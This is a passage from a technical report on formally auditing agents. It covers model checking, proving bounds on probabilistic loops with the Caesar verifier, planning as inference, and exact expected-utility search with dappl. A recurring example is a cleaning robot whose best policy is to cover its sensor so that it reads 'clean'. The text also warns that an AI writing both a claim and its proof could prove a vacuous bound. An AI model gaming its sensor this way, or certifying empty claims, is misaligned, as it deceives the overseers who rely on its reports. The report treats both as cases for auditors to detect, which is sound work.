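| Anonymous web browsing | 359,622 | 19 | Matsumoto and colleagues |
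| Reliable circuit (NAND) | 18,826,082 | 25 | Matsumoto and colleagues |
| Bluetooth | more than 10^10 | 34 | Kwiatkowska and colleagues |

Even the largest of these would fit into 34 Boolean variables, fewer than many short programs have. People who use model checkers therefore usually write a simplified model of the system by hand. In one study, researchers at the engineering company ABB estimated the reliability of a control system with more than 100 components, using a Markov chain that described how component failures affect the whole system.

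Simplified models can still reveal mistakes that experts have missed. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe how checking the NAND circuit design exposed a flaw in an earlier mathematical analysis. In another case, researchers checked two airbag system designs against safety standards and identified the exact causes of the violations. Model checking on particular rings also supported a conjecture about which starting position makes Herman's protocol slowest. A proof for rings of every size came more than ten years later.

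Researchers have increasingly used these tools to produce policies as well as to check them, especially for robots. In one long-running project, mobile robots in offices and care homes ran a model checker as part of their control software and recalculated their plans as their maps of the building changed. In another, an underwater vehicle collected data from a network of sensors. In a real-world trial, the model checker's policies did better than policies designed by hand.

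## Proving bounds on programs with loops

Researchers could check the conjecture about Herman's protocol only on particular rings, because a model checker has to list the states before it can calculate anything. A deductive verifier works on the text of the program, so one proof can cover every number of computers, packets or attempts.

### Working backwards

A pre-expectation is the expected final value of a quantity, written as a function of the program's starting state. The calculation starts with the quantity itself and goes through the program from the last line to the first, changing the formula at each line. *Highly Incremental* (Schröer and Katoen, 2026) gives a compact set of rules for these changes. In the table below, X is the formula so far, and [b] is 1 if condition b holds and 0 otherwise.

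| Program | New formula |
|---|---|
| `x = a` | X with a in place of x |
| `reward a` | a + X |
| A with probability p, otherwise B | p × (X carried back through A) + (1 − p) × (X carried back through B) |
| if b then A else B | [b] × (X carried back through A) + [not b] × (X carried back through B) |
| while b do A | the smallest Y for which Y = [b] × (Y carried back through A) + [not b] × X |

For the cleaning robot at the start of this report, the quantity could be [reads_clean], whose average is the probability of a "clean" reading. Working backward through the sensor step gives 0.9 × [room_clean] + 0.1 × [not room_clean]. Working backward through the cleaning attempt then gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, as before. If the program has a variable q instead of 0.8, the same steps give 0.1 + 0.8q. If the robot has a choice of actions, the rule takes the larger value for the best policy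 or the smaller value for the worst.

Every rule except the one for loops can be applied mechanically. The loop rule defines Y in terms of itself, and no general procedure can solve for Y.

### A coin and a counter

This loop adds one to c each time a fair coin lands heads, and stops at the first tails:

```
running = true
while running:
    if flip 0.5 then c = c + 1
    else running = false
```

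A fair coin lands heads once, on average, before the first tails, so the expected final value of c should be its starting value plus one. To prove it is no higher, a verifier needs an invariant, which is a guess for Y. The guess proves an upper bound if its average after one pass never exceeds its value before the pass, and it is at least c when the loop ends.

The obvious guess is c + 1. After heads, the counter is c + 1 and the guess gives c + 2. After tails, the counter is still c and the guess gives c + 1. The average is c + 1.5, which is more than c + 1, so the guess fails even though the bound is true. It fails because it still includes one more head after the coin has landed tails.

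A better guess is c + 1 while the loop is running and c once it has stopped. This guess passes because it becomes c + 2 after heads and c after tails, which average to exactly c + 1, and because it equals the final counter once the loop has stopped.

One pass is enough because of an argument called Park induction. Suppose every run that doesn't finish within a given number of rounds has the value zero. With no rounds, the average is zero, which is below the guess. Each further round applies the loop rule to a formula that is no greater than the guess, so the result is no greater than the guess either. If c starts at 0, the averages are 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.6875 and so on, approaching 1 without passing it. Because the proof treats c as a variable, it establishes the bound for every starting value at once.

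Optimistic value iteration makes the same check when it guesses an upper bound and runs one more round. Its guess is a list with one number per state, whereas a formula can cover infinitely many states.

The guess can also be higher than the true value. The robot in the last section scrubs until its sensor reads "clean", and leaves the room dirty about 2.4% of the time. A guess of 3% for a robot still at work in a dirty room passes the check, since 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.03 = 0.0254 is below 0.03. The bound also holds for every robot that scrubs more reliably or has a sensor that misreads dirty rooms less often, because both changes make the sum smaller.

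A technique called k-induction can repair the failed guess c + 1 automatically. With k = 2, it replaces the guess in each state with the smaller of the guess and its value after one pass. The smaller value is c + 1 while the loop is running and c once it has stopped, which is the better guess given earlier.

*Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) notes that Park induction for upper bounds does not assume that the program stops or that the quantity has a maximum, and extends the method to several quantities at once. In one example, a loop runs k times, and an open choice on each pass adds one to either x or y. The invariant consists of the pairs (x + k, y) and (x, y + k) and all their mixtures. An auditor could use the same approach to find how much reward an agent has to give up to cause less damage.

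### Lower bounds and other traps

Some audit questions need a lower bound, such as whether a robot cleans at least 50 rooms on average before it breaks down. Reversing the inequality in Park induction can prove false lower bounds. For the coin loop, one guess is c + 1 + 2^c while the loop is running and c once it has stopped. After one pass, the guess equals c + 2 + 2 × 2^c if the coin lands heads and c if it lands tails. The average is c + 1 + 2^c, the same as before the pass, so the guess satisfies the reversed inequality. This would mean that the expected final value from c = 0 is at least 2, but it is 1.

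In 2019, Hark and colleagues published a sound rule that adds conditions from the optional stopping theorem, a result in probability theory. One condition limits how much the guess may change in a pass through the loop. The correct guess meets it because it always changes by 1, but the false one fails because its change, 1 + 2^c, has no upper bound.

For probabilities, another option is to count runs that never end as successes, because induction then works for lower bounds. *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach for Rabin's protocol, which selects one of several competing processes by repeated coin flips. With two or more processes, the probability that the protocol selects exactly one, plus the probability that it runs forever, is at least 2/3. An auditor who relies on such a bound also has to prove that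 the program stops, because a program that does nothing forever would score 1 and satisfy the bound.

Bounding an expected value conditioned on an observation requires both upper and lower bounds. In an example from the same paper, a program flips three fair coins to get a number from 1 to 8 and observes that the number is at most 6. The expected value before rescaling is (1 + 2 + … + 6)/8 = 2.625, and the observation holds with probability 0.75. To prove that the conditional expected value is at most 2.625/0.75 = 3.5, the verifier needs an upper bound on the numerator and a lower bound on the denominator.

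Schröer and Katoen show that it is unsound to measure an agent's average working time by adding it up in a counter and taking the counter's average value at the end. A run that never ends contributes nothing to that average, so an agent that works forever appears to take no time. Adding a reward of 1 on each pass through the loop instead gives the right answer, infinity.

Their main contribution is a way to calculate more than the average cost. Suppose a web server repeats a one-second database call until it succeeds, with probability 1/2 each time. A second server spends half a second preparing a cache, after which each call succeeds with probability 2/3. Both take 2 seconds on average, but the variance is 2 for the first server and 0.75 for the second. To calculate the variance, the method needs the average of the squared time. When the elapsed time grows from τ to τ + 1 seconds, its square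 grows by (τ + 1)² − τ² = 2τ + 1, so the method assigns a reward of 2τ + 1 to each pass through the loop. For the first server, the expected total reward is 6, so the variance is 6 − 2² = 2. The same technique gives the probability that a cost exceeds a budget, which may matter more to an auditor than the average cost.

### How Caesar checks a proof

Caesar automates these checks. In its language, HeyVL, the coin loop looks like this:

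```
coproc count_heads(start: UInt) -> (c: UInt)
  pre start + 1
  post c
{
  c = start
  var running: Bool = true
  @invariant(ite(running, c + 1, c))
  while running {
    var heads: Bool = flip(0.5)
    if heads { c = c + 1 } else { running = false }
  }
}
```

The `post` line gives the quantity, and the `pre` line gives the bound in terms of the input. The keyword `coproc` specifies an upper bound, and `proc` would specify a lower one. `ite` means "if, then, else".

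Caesar first replaces the loop with statements that check the invariant for a single pass from an arbitrary state. It then works backwards through the program to produce an inequality that must hold in every state. Finally, it uses Z3 to search for values that break the inequality. Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula of logic and arithmetic. With c + 1 as the invariant, c = 0 breaks the inequality, since 1.5 is greater than 1, and the editor marks the line with a warning that the invariant may not be inductive. With the correct invariant, no values break it, so the bound is proved.

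Z3 can always settle the question if the program and the bounds use only linear arithmetic and the proof uses invariants, k-induction or unrolling. Many useful bounds contain powers or long sums, which the user defines with axioms, and Z3 may then fail to reach an answer. A mistaken axiom is worse, because Caesar assumes axioms are true and could prove a false bound from them.

The failure of c + 1 did not refute the bound. What a proof rule can prove or refute depends on whether the value it gives may be too high or too low, as Schröer and colleagues explain in the 2026 tool paper:

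| Claim | To prove it | To refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The expected value is at most B | A rule that never gives too low a value, such as Park induction | A rule that never gives too high a value, such as unrolling |
| The expected value is at least B | A rule that never gives too high a value, such as optional stopping | A rule that never gives too low a value, such as Park induction |

Unrolling follows the loop for a fixed number of rounds and counts unfinished runs as zero. For the coin loop from c = 0, the fifth round gives 0.6875. This result refutes a claim that the average is at most 0.6, even though the calculation leaves out infinitely many runs.

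Caesar can also translate programs without special verification statements into an MDP and pass it to the model checker Storm. Storm calculates the expected value directly, without using the invariants, but only if the model has finitely many states. Otherwise, it can only compute bounds from part of the model. Running Storm could be a useful first step for an auditor, since results for a few small cases may show that a claim is false or suggest a general formula.

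### A protocol of any size

The tool paper's main example is the packet protocol mentioned earlier, the bounded retransmission protocol. Each attempt to send a packet fails with probability 0.01. After a set number of failed attempts at one packet, the protocol gives up on the whole file. With n packets and m attempts per packet, the claim is that the probability of giving up is at most

1 − (1 − 0.01^m)^n

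The formula follows from the chance that all m attempts at one packet fail, which is 0.01^m. For a proof, the invariant also has to cover every point in the middle of a transmission. Suppose r packets remain and the current one has already failed f times. One invariant that works is

1 − (1 − 0.01^(m − f)) × (1 − 0.01^m)^(r − 1)

With probability 0.99 the next attempt succeeds, so r falls by one and f returns to zero. Otherwise f rises by one. The probability-weighted average of the two new values equals the old value for all n and m.

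For 1,000 packets, the bound is 9.5% with two attempts per packet and 0.1% with three. For a million packets, the bound is 63% with three attempts and 0.01% with five. A designer can use these bounds to see how the number of attempts has to grow with the size of the file.

### The 2023 evaluation

Schröer and colleagues tested Caesar in 2023 on 41 verification problems from the literature, including communication protocols, random walks and randomised algorithms. The HeyVL programs ranged from 19 to 270 lines. The 270-line program exceeded the 10-second limit, and the others took 0.2 seconds on average and 2.3 at most. The longest program Caesar verified had 224 lines and took 0.02 seconds.

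A program's length is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The program that failed was a version of the retransmission protocol, checked by k-induction with k = 23, and the formula grows exponentially with k. The same protocol took 0.03 seconds with k = 5 and 0.46 seconds with k = 11. A good invariant avoids this growth because it needs only one pass.

People supplied the invariants and chose the proof rules. The times measure only how long Caesar took to check this work, and the paper does not report how long the work itself took. For an auditor with an unfamiliar program, finding the invariant is likely to take far longer than checking it.

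The 2026 tool paper has no new timings, because the field lacks a standard set of test problems. It adds more proof rules, the connection to Storm, warnings when a user combines rules in an unsound way, and explanations that trace a failed proof back to the responsible lines. Around 160 students used Caesar in two university courses, and about 60 more used it at a summer school. Researchers have used it to prove that Ben-Or's protocol, which lets computers agree on a value even if some fail, finishes with probability 1. Programs that draw continuous values need an additional proof rule, and Schröer and colleagues expect this to make machine-learning software difficult to verify.

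### Finding invariants automatically

Researchers have worked on automatic invariant synthesis for years. Bao, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) treat it as a regression problem, training a model to predict the average final value from the starting state. For the coin loop, simulations from c = 0, 1, 2 and so on would give averages near 1, 2, 3 if the loop is still running in the starting state, and exactly 0, 1, 2 if it has already stopped. Fitting a formula to this data could produce the right invariant. The simulations are only approximate, but they can't lead to a false bound if a verifier checks the invariant.

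Haase, Batz and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Functions Meet Occupation Measures*, look for invariants based on occupation measures, which give the expected number of visits to each state. Starting from c = 0, the coin loop flips once with the counter at 0, an average of 1/2 times with it at 1, 1/4 times with it at 2, and so on. The generating function for these visits is 2/(2 − x). Each flip has a 1/2 chance of landing tails and ending the loop, so the generating function for the final counter is half of this, 1/(2 − x), the same one that described coin flips earlier. *Polar* (2026) presents a tool that uses algebra to analyse loops with or without random choices.

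According to Schröer and colleagues, automatic methods often accept only a restricted class of programs. Caesar does not yet include any automatic methods, but its developers plan to add classical methods and language models.

### Language models as proof writers

A language model can propose invariants without having to be trusted, because the verifier rejects wrong guesses. So far, published work on this seems to concern programs without random choices. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 866 verification problems. Its system checks directly whether each proposed invariant helps to prove the claim, and it outperformed earlier verifiers based on language models. Asking for several proposals and keeping the best improved the results. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) also found that models often needed many attempts to produce one correct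 invariant. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) repeatedly proposes, checks and revises ranking functions, quantities that fall on every pass through a loop and so prove that it ends.

The models in the 2025 papers are now old, and AI systems have since written far harder proofs. In November 2026, Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that no reasonably small formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, which had been a central open problem since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with Lean versions. Aaronson (2026),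 in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers this a much stricter standard than journals normally demand.

Finding the invariant for a typical protocol is a small problem compared with these results. The shortage of people who can write invariants may therefore soon stop being the main obstacle to deductive verification, although nobody appears to have published a test on probabilistic loops.

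Lean can also check the rules that a verifier relies on, which can be wrong in subtle ways. Suppose a procedure flips a fair coin and aborts on heads, so that the average of x afterwards is half what it was before. Schröer and colleagues found that under the standard encoding of procedure calls, which is sound for ordinary programs, a verifier would accept the false claim that a program calling this procedure does not lower the average of x. They added a statement to HeyVL to prevent this. *Countable Nondeterminism in Weighted Programming with an Application to Mechanized Foundations* (2026) gives the first Lean-checked proof that a pre-expectation calculus agrees with the step-by-step behaviour of programs that have unbounded loops, choices among infinitely many options, and rewards. The proof covers the calculus but not the code of Caesar or Z3, which could still contain errors.

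Some Lean proofs cover a randomised algorithm directly. A single theorem in *Polynomial-Time Differentially Private Synthetic Graph Release with Nearly-Linear Additive Error* (2026) establishes the privacy, accuracy and running time of an algorithm for publishing an artificial version of a private network. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and exact draws from continuous distributions, which computers only approximate.

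A person still has to read what the theorem claims. If an AI system writes both the claim and the proof, it could prove that a protocol fails with probability at most 1, which is true of every protocol. For the retransmission protocol, the reviewer can skip the proof but has to check that 0.01 is a realistic failure rate for the channel and that attempts fail independently. If interference lasts for several attempts, the true probability of giving up could be far higher than the proved bound.

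## Computing the best action exactly in programs with utilities

The packet protocol in the last section follows fixed rules, so a proof can start from what it does at each step. An agent program has a decision rule instead, and the auditor has to work out which action that rule selects. Two common rules look similar in code but can lead to very different actions.

Suppose an agent can take a sure payment of 1, or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Both are worth 1 on average, so a program that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them:

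```
choose [sure, gamble]
| sure   -> reward 1
| gamble -> if flip 0.1 then reward 10 else reward 0
```

The second program treats the choice as one more coin flip and conditions on high reward:

```
gamble = flip 0.5
r = if gamble then (if flip 0.1 then 10 else 0) else 1
observe flip(exp(r - 10))
return gamble
```

The `observe` line keeps each run with a probability proportional to e^r. Subtracting 10 serves only to prevent that probability from exceeding 1. The program's posterior probability of choosing the gamble is 0.999.

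### Conditioning on high reward

The figure of 0.999 comes from the average weight of the runs behind each option:

- sure payment: e^1 = 2.7
- gamble: 0.1 × e^10 + 0.9 × e^0 = 2,202.6 + 0.9 = 2,203.5

The gamble's share of the total weight is 2,203.5/2,206.2, or 0.999. After conditioning, the agent wins in 99.96% of the gambling runs, although the code gives it a 10% chance of winning.

The agent would still prefer the gamble if the odds were much worse or the losses much larger. If the gamble won only once in 10,000 tries, it would be worth 0.001 on average, and the program would still pick it 54% of the time. If losing instead had a utility of −1,000, the gamble would be worth −899 on average, and the program would still pick it with probability 0.999.

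Choosing actions this way is called planning as inference. Its appeal is that general-purpose inference software can do the planning. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that it works well when the result of each action is certain, because the course of action with the highest reward then gets the highest probability. When results are random, the method values an action by the logarithm of the average of e^reward, whereas ordinary planning uses the average reward. For the gamble, this value is log(2,203.5) = 7.7, so the agent behaves as if the gamble guaranteed a reward of 7.7.

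Levine attributes the optimism to conditioning on high reward, which changes the probability of every random event that affects the reward, including events the agent can't influence. In effect, the agent gets to choose the result of the coin flip as well as its own action, with a penalty for departing from the true odds.

Tolpin and Dobkin found the same mistake in a published algorithm for a chase between a sheriff and a thief, and reproduced it in a simpler example. Alice wants to avoid Bob, who goes to the first of two bars 55% of the time. Her best policy is to always go to the second bar, where she avoids him 55% of the time. The faulty algorithm conditions her choice on where Bob will be, as if she already knew. It sends her to the second bar only 55% of the time and predicts that she will avoid him every time. If she followed this advice without knowing where Bob was, she would avoid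 him 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 50.5% of the time.

When a reward can take only two values, conditioning at least ranks the actions correctly. For the cleaning robot at the start of this report, conditioning on a "clean" reading gives covering the sensor a probability of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.74), or 56%. A robot that sampled its action from this distribution would clean the room 44% of the time, while a maximising robot would always cover the sensor. An auditor who assumed the wrong decision rule would therefore mispredict the robot's behaviour, even with a perfect copy of its world model and goal.

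### Proposed corrections

Levine's correction holds the probabilities of the environment fixed and lets inference change only the policy. The gamble is then worth its average, 1, and the agent picks each option half the time. The corrected agent maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, so it still sometimes picks inferior actions. In a single decision, an action worth 1 less than another is e times less likely. Multiplying every reward by a large number brings the agent close to maximising reward alone.

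Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, removes the optimism by first averaging each policy's reward over all chance events and then weighting the policy by e raised to that average. For a single decision, this produces the same probabilities as Levine's correction, but the two differ when the agent can return to a state. In one of his examples, the first action gives no reward and leads back to the start half the time, while the second gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Tolpin's agent commits to one action for the whole episode and picks the second with probability 0.73. The entropy-seeking agent picks it with probability 0.55, because returning to the start gives it another chance to act randomly.

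The inference algorithm can also reintroduce the effect of luck. Tolpin's algorithm simulates several policies side by side and favours those that score well. In a small grid where half the moves go astray, the agent starts next to a swamp and should first step away from it. The algorithm mostly recommended that step when the same random errors in movement applied to every simulated policy, but often recommended the short, risky route to the goal when each policy had its own errors. A policy can score well in a single simulation through luck, and using the same errors for all of them removes much of that advantage.

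Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, put a dial on the optimism. They define the value of a policy as (1/λ) × log of the average of e^(λ × reward), where λ is a positive number that sets the appetite for risk. As λ approaches zero, this value approaches ordinary expected reward. For the gamble, it changes as follows:

| λ | Value of the gamble | Value of the sure payment | Chance of gambling if the program conditions on λ × reward |
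|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.70 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 1 | 0.515 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.500 |

The last column shows why shrinking the rewards isn't enough in a program that conditions on them. With λ = 0.01, the agent no longer overrates the gamble, but it would about half the time choose an option worth nothing. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues avoid this by maximising over policies rather than reading the action off the posterior. They conclude that planning is a distinct type of inference, and that the standard types are adequate substitutes only in environments with little randomness.

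Researchers are still working on this problem. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) warns that conditioning on a goal favours runs in which chance events bring it about, and describes an entropy term that makes the agent maximise expected reward again. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) treats different values of λ as different attitudes to risk. Some designers may want a risk-seeking agent, but an auditor should not have to infer the agent's attitude to risk from an `observe` line.

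### Expected utility as pairs of numbers

Dappl avoids these problems by computing the maximum expected utility (MEU) directly. Its umbrella program has only two policies, worth −3.5 with the umbrella and −10 without, so they are easy to compare by hand. For larger programs, dappl compiles the code into a binary decision diagram, as Dice does, but each node must track utility as well as probability.

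It does this with the expectation semiring. A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the usual rules of arithmetic, though it may lack subtraction and division. Here each value is a pair (p, u), where p is the probability of some set of runs and u is the utility they contribute to the overall average. The operations are

(p, u) + (q, v) = (p + q, u + v)
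(p, u) × (q, v) = (pq, pv + qu)

Addition combines alternatives, such as rain and dry weather. Multiplication combines things that happen together, by multiplying their probabilities and adding their rewards after scaling each reward by the probability of the other part. The combined reward is therefore pv + qu.

A 10% chance of rain is the pair (0.1, 0), and a reward of 10 is (1, 10). For the policy of taking the umbrella:

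- rain: (0.1, 0) × (1, 10) = (0.1, 1)
- dry: (0.9, 0) × (1, −5) = (0.9, −4.5)
- total: (0.1, 1) + (0.9, −4.5) = (1, −3.5)

The second number of the total is the expected utility. If the program observes rain, only the first pair remains, and dividing its utility by its probability gives an expected utility of 1/0.1 = 10. The calculation takes one pass through the diagram, as it does for a probability, so shared parts save just as much work.

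That division can bring the optimism back. Cho and colleagues define the value of a policy as its average utility over the runs that satisfy the observations under that policy. If a programmer adds `observe` to the gamble's branch to require a win, the gamble's value becomes 10 and dappl picks it. The answer is correct for the program as written, but no real agent can condition on a result it hasn't seen. An auditor should therefore check that every observation concerns something the agent knows before it acts.

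### Why the maximum has to come last

It would be convenient to find the best policy in the same pass, by taking the larger value at each node that stands for a decision. This can give the wrong answer. Suppose the diagram for the umbrella program tests the weather first and the decision second. The pass works from the bottom up, so it makes the decision separately for each kind of weather:

- rain: the larger of 10 and −100 is 10
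- dry: the larger of −5 and 0 is 0
- average: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

The true MEU is −3.5. The value of 1 belongs to somebody who sees the weather before deciding and takes the umbrella only when it rains. In general, for a decision x and a chance event y,

max over x of (sum over y of f(x, y)) ≤ sum over y of (max over x of f(x, y))

because an agent that learns y first can always ignore it.

So the position of a `choose` statement also matters. If a programmer moves the umbrella decision inside an `if rainy` statement, with a separate `choose` in each branch, the program describes an agent that knows the weather. The correct MEU is then 1, even though the rewards and the chance of rain are unchanged. An auditor should compare what each `choose` can depend on with what the real agent can sense.

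One way to get the order right is to put every decision at the top of the diagram, so that the maximum comes last. Derkinderen and De Raedt did this in *Algebraic Circuits for Decision Theoretic Inference and Learning* for DT-ProbLog, which adds decisions and utilities to ProbLog, a probabilistic language based on logical rules. Researchers call the general task two-level algebraic model counting (2AMC), because one level sums over chance events and the other maximises over decisions.

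Putting the decisions first can force a worse variable order. In the alarm company's diagram, putting all the locks before all the cameras raised the number of nodes from 40 to about two million. If the company had to decide which rooms to lock, the locks would be decisions, and it would have to use the large diagram. *Efficient Knowledge Compilation Beyond Weighted Model Counting* (2022) relaxes the rule somewhat by letting variables whose values are determined by the decisions appear among them. It finds that compiling is usually much faster than trying every policy.

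Derkinderen and De Raedt also offer a method that does not restrict the order. It replaces each yes-or-no decision with a number between 0 and 1, gradually adjusts these numbers to raise the expected utility, and rounds them at the end. The search can stop at a policy that is only better than its neighbours. It restarts from random points to reduce this risk, but may still miss the best policy. An agent might well plan this way, but an auditor who wants to rule out a better policy needs an exact method.

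### Pruning partial policies

Dappl also leaves the variable order free but keeps the guarantee. It uses the incorrect calculation above as an upper bound. For the umbrella program, this bound is 1, so no policy is worth more than 1, though the MEU itself is lower. When some decisions are already fixed, the same calculation gives an upper bound on the value of every policy that includes them.

Branch-and-bound search uses these limits to skip policies. Suppose the person with the umbrella also has to decide whether to wear boots, which adds 2 in the rain and subtracts 1 in dry weather. There are four policies, and the search could go as follows:

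1. Fix "umbrella" and leave the boots open. The limit is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.3, so this branch is worth exploring.
2. Umbrella with boots is worth −4.2, and umbrella without boots is worth −3.5. The best value so far is −3.5.
3. Fix "no umbrella" and leave the boots open. The limit is 0.1 × (−98) + 0.9 × 0 = −9.8.
4. This limit is below −3.5, so the search skips both policies without an umbrella.

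The saving here is trivial, but with twenty yes-or-no decisions still open, the same comparison would rule out about a million policies if the limit was too low. Computing each limit takes time polynomial in the size of the diagram, which dappl compiles only once. If no limit is low enough to rule out any policies, the search has to go through all of them, and their number doubles with each additional yes-or-no decision.

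Observations complicate the limits because a policy can affect the probability of the evidence. The policy's value is then a ratio, so dappl needs an upper limit on the utility and a lower limit on the probability of the evidence. Cho and colleagues prove that the search still finds the best policy.

### Acting on the best guess

Some agents decide what is most likely true and act as if it were certain, rather than maximising expected utility or conditioning on reward. Cho and colleagues built a second language, pineappl, in which a program can find the most likely values of some variables, given the evidence, and use them in later lines. Pineappl finds these values with the same branch-and-bound search.

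The paper's example is a doctor who sees a patient with a headache and makes the most likely diagnosis. Half of all people have a disease. Of those who have it, 70% get a headache, compared with 10% of the others. A wrong diagnosis causes complications with probability 0.4, and a missed disease causes them with probability 0.9. The paper gives the probability that the patient has the disease as 0.92, but it should be 0.35/(0.35 + 0.05) = 0.875, which leads to the same diagnosis.

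The program's final line then computes the probability of complications without conditioning on the headache. The result, 0.2, is the complication rate if the doctor gives everybody this diagnosis. The paper's description concerns a patient with a headache. Conditioning on the headache changes only a few characters of code and gives 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.05, which is also exact.

Acting on the best guess can be a poor rule. If only 10% of people had the disease, a patient with a headache would have it with probability 0.07/(0.07 + 0.09), or about 0.44. The doctor would guess that the patient is healthy, and the risk of complications would be 0.44 × 0.9, or 39%. Diagnosing the disease would reduce the risk to 0.56 × 0.4, or 23%.

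In tests on four Bayesian networks, ProbLog completed no queries of this kind on the two larger ones, Alarm and Insurance, while pineappl solved many. Pineappl also ran programs with up to 140 such guesses in a row, each made partway through the program, and its running time grew only with the square of the number of guesses.

### Dappl against ProbLog

Cho and colleagues compared dappl with ProbLog 2, which tries every policy, and with Derkinderen and De Raedt's decisions-first method. No standard test problems exist for MEU, so they generated some from three well-known Bayesian networks. They turned the variables at the top of each network into decisions, added more decisions at random if there were fewer than four, and attached random utilities between 0 and 100 to the remaining outcomes. The average times in milliseconds were:

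| Network | dappl | ProbLog 2 | Decisions first | Partial policies that dappl skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 1.0 | 15.2 | 19.4 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 1.4 | 28.6 | 86.5 | 7.6 |
| Survey | 8.3 | 319 | 16,533 | 3.4 |

A second way of attaching utilities gave the same winner on all three networks. In five of the six tests, the decisions-first method took longer than trying every policy, which shows how much a bad variable order can slow the computation.

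These networks are, however, much smaller than those on which Dice can compute probabilities. Dappl also pruned only a few partial policies per problem, so much of its advantage probably comes from compiling a compact diagram once. The results show that dappl's method is better for problems of this kind, but not how large a decision problem it can handle.

Dappl did poorly on a router-diagnosis problem. A network contains pairs of routers arranged like the rungs of a ladder, and the agent earns a reward if it picks a faulty one. When the agent had only one try, dappl was at best marginally faster than its competitors, and the decisions-first method did particularly well. Cho and colleagues suggest that there is little to prune because many policies have similar values.

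The upper limits can be far too high. In a simplified version, exactly one of 16 routers is faulty, all are equally likely, and finding the faulty one earns 1, so every pick is worth 1/16. If the diagram tests the routers before the decision, the upper limit is the value for an agent that already knows which router is faulty. That limit is 1 with all 16 picks open. After the search has ruled out ten picks, it is still 6/16, far above the 1/16 that any real policy can achieve, so the search skips nothing. Branch-and-bound works best when knowing the chance events in advance would help the agent little. Putting the decision first adds almost no computation here, because there is only one decision and it has little to do with how the network works inside.

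When the agent could retry after a failure, dappl did better than the decisions-first method on a ladder of eight routers. Still, dappl ran out of time with three tries, though it found the answer with four, because its running time depended on the randomly generated rewards and on which decision the search considered first. An auditor whose search doesn't finish might get an answer by changing which decision it considers first.

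### Grid worlds

The other difficult test is a standard planning problem. A robot starts in the corner of a square grid and tries to reach a goal while avoiding traps, and each move has some chance of going in the wrong direction. Dappl was significantly faster than both ProbLog methods overall. On a 5×5 grid, ProbLog 2 timed out when the robot had three moves, and Dappl timed out after five minutes when the robot had four.

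Value iteration, the standard method of probabilistic model checkers, solves grids of this size in microseconds. It is faster because it avoids searching through every policy. The robot can be in at most 1 position before its first move, 3 before its second, 6 before its third and 10 before its fourth. A policy picks one of four directions in each of these 20 cases, so there can be up to 4^20 policies, or about a trillion. Value iteration works backwards from the last move and compares only the four directions in each case, which takes 80 small calculations.

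This shortcut is valid because the robot sees its position before every move, so the maximum belongs inside the sum. The person with the umbrella can't see the weather, so the shortcut would give the wrong answer of 1.

Cho and colleagues point out that value iteration, unlike their method, may never reach the exact answer, but four rounds are enough for a robot that moves only four times. Their stronger point is that value iteration works poorly when each state combines many variables. A one-time decision that depends on forty uncertain facts would suit dappl much better than the robot problem does.

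Venturato, Derkinderen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference and Learning in Dynamic Decision Networks Using Knowledge Compilation*, combine the two approaches. Their tool, mapl-cirup, compiles a single time step into a decisions-first diagram and reuses it in every round of value iteration, updating only the expected future utilities. In their example, a monkey throws mud at you. Being hit has a utility of −10 and moving has a utility of −1. If the monkey has just missed, its next throw hits with probability 0.8 if you stay and 0.5 if you move. The first round counts only immediate utility, so staying is better, with a utility of 0 against −1 for moving. In the second round, staying has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−10) = −8 and moving has −1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −6, so moving is better.

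The diagram can be exponentially smaller than a full table of transitions, so each step takes less computation. But the tool still goes through the states one at a time, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 30 Boolean variables, it would make about a billion passes through the diagram in every round.

An auditor can often tell from the program which method to try first. If the agent acts many times but each situation is simple to describe, value iteration is the obvious choice. If the agent makes a few decisions under many interacting uncertainties, dappl is more promising. If those decisions also affect the rest of the program in only a few places, putting the decisions first may be even faster.

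### The runner-up and the margin

An auditor who sees only the best action cannot tell how much better it is than the alternatives. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility 6.5 higher than leaving it, while the gamble and the sure payment tie. When actions tie, even a tiny error in the world model can change which one the agent chooses.

The predicted best action remains the best if every policy's value is off by less than half the margin. For a single uncertain number, the auditor can find the exact value at which the best action changes. If the chance of rain is p, taking the umbrella is worth 15p − 5 and leaving it is worth −100p, so taking it is better whenever p is above 5/115, or about 4.3%. The program assumes 10%, so the true chance would have to be less than half that before the best action changed.

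When a program has several decisions, the margin over the second-best policy may not show how close any one decision is. In the version with boots, the second-best policy is to take the umbrella and wear the boots, which is only 0.7 below the best. An auditor who cares about the umbrella needs to compare the best policy with the best one that leaves the umbrella at home, which is 6.5 worse. The auditor can find that policy by fixing the umbrella decision and running the search again. The first search already proves a margin of at least 6.3, because it skipped this branch based on an upper limit of −9.8 on its utility.

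The same procedure measures how much expected utility an agent loses by obeying a safety rule. The auditor removes the forbidden action from the program, computes the MEU again, and subtracts the result from the original MEU. For the cleaning robot, the loss is 0.21, so a penalty for covering the sensor has to exceed 0.21, and it has to be larger still if some violations go unnoticed.

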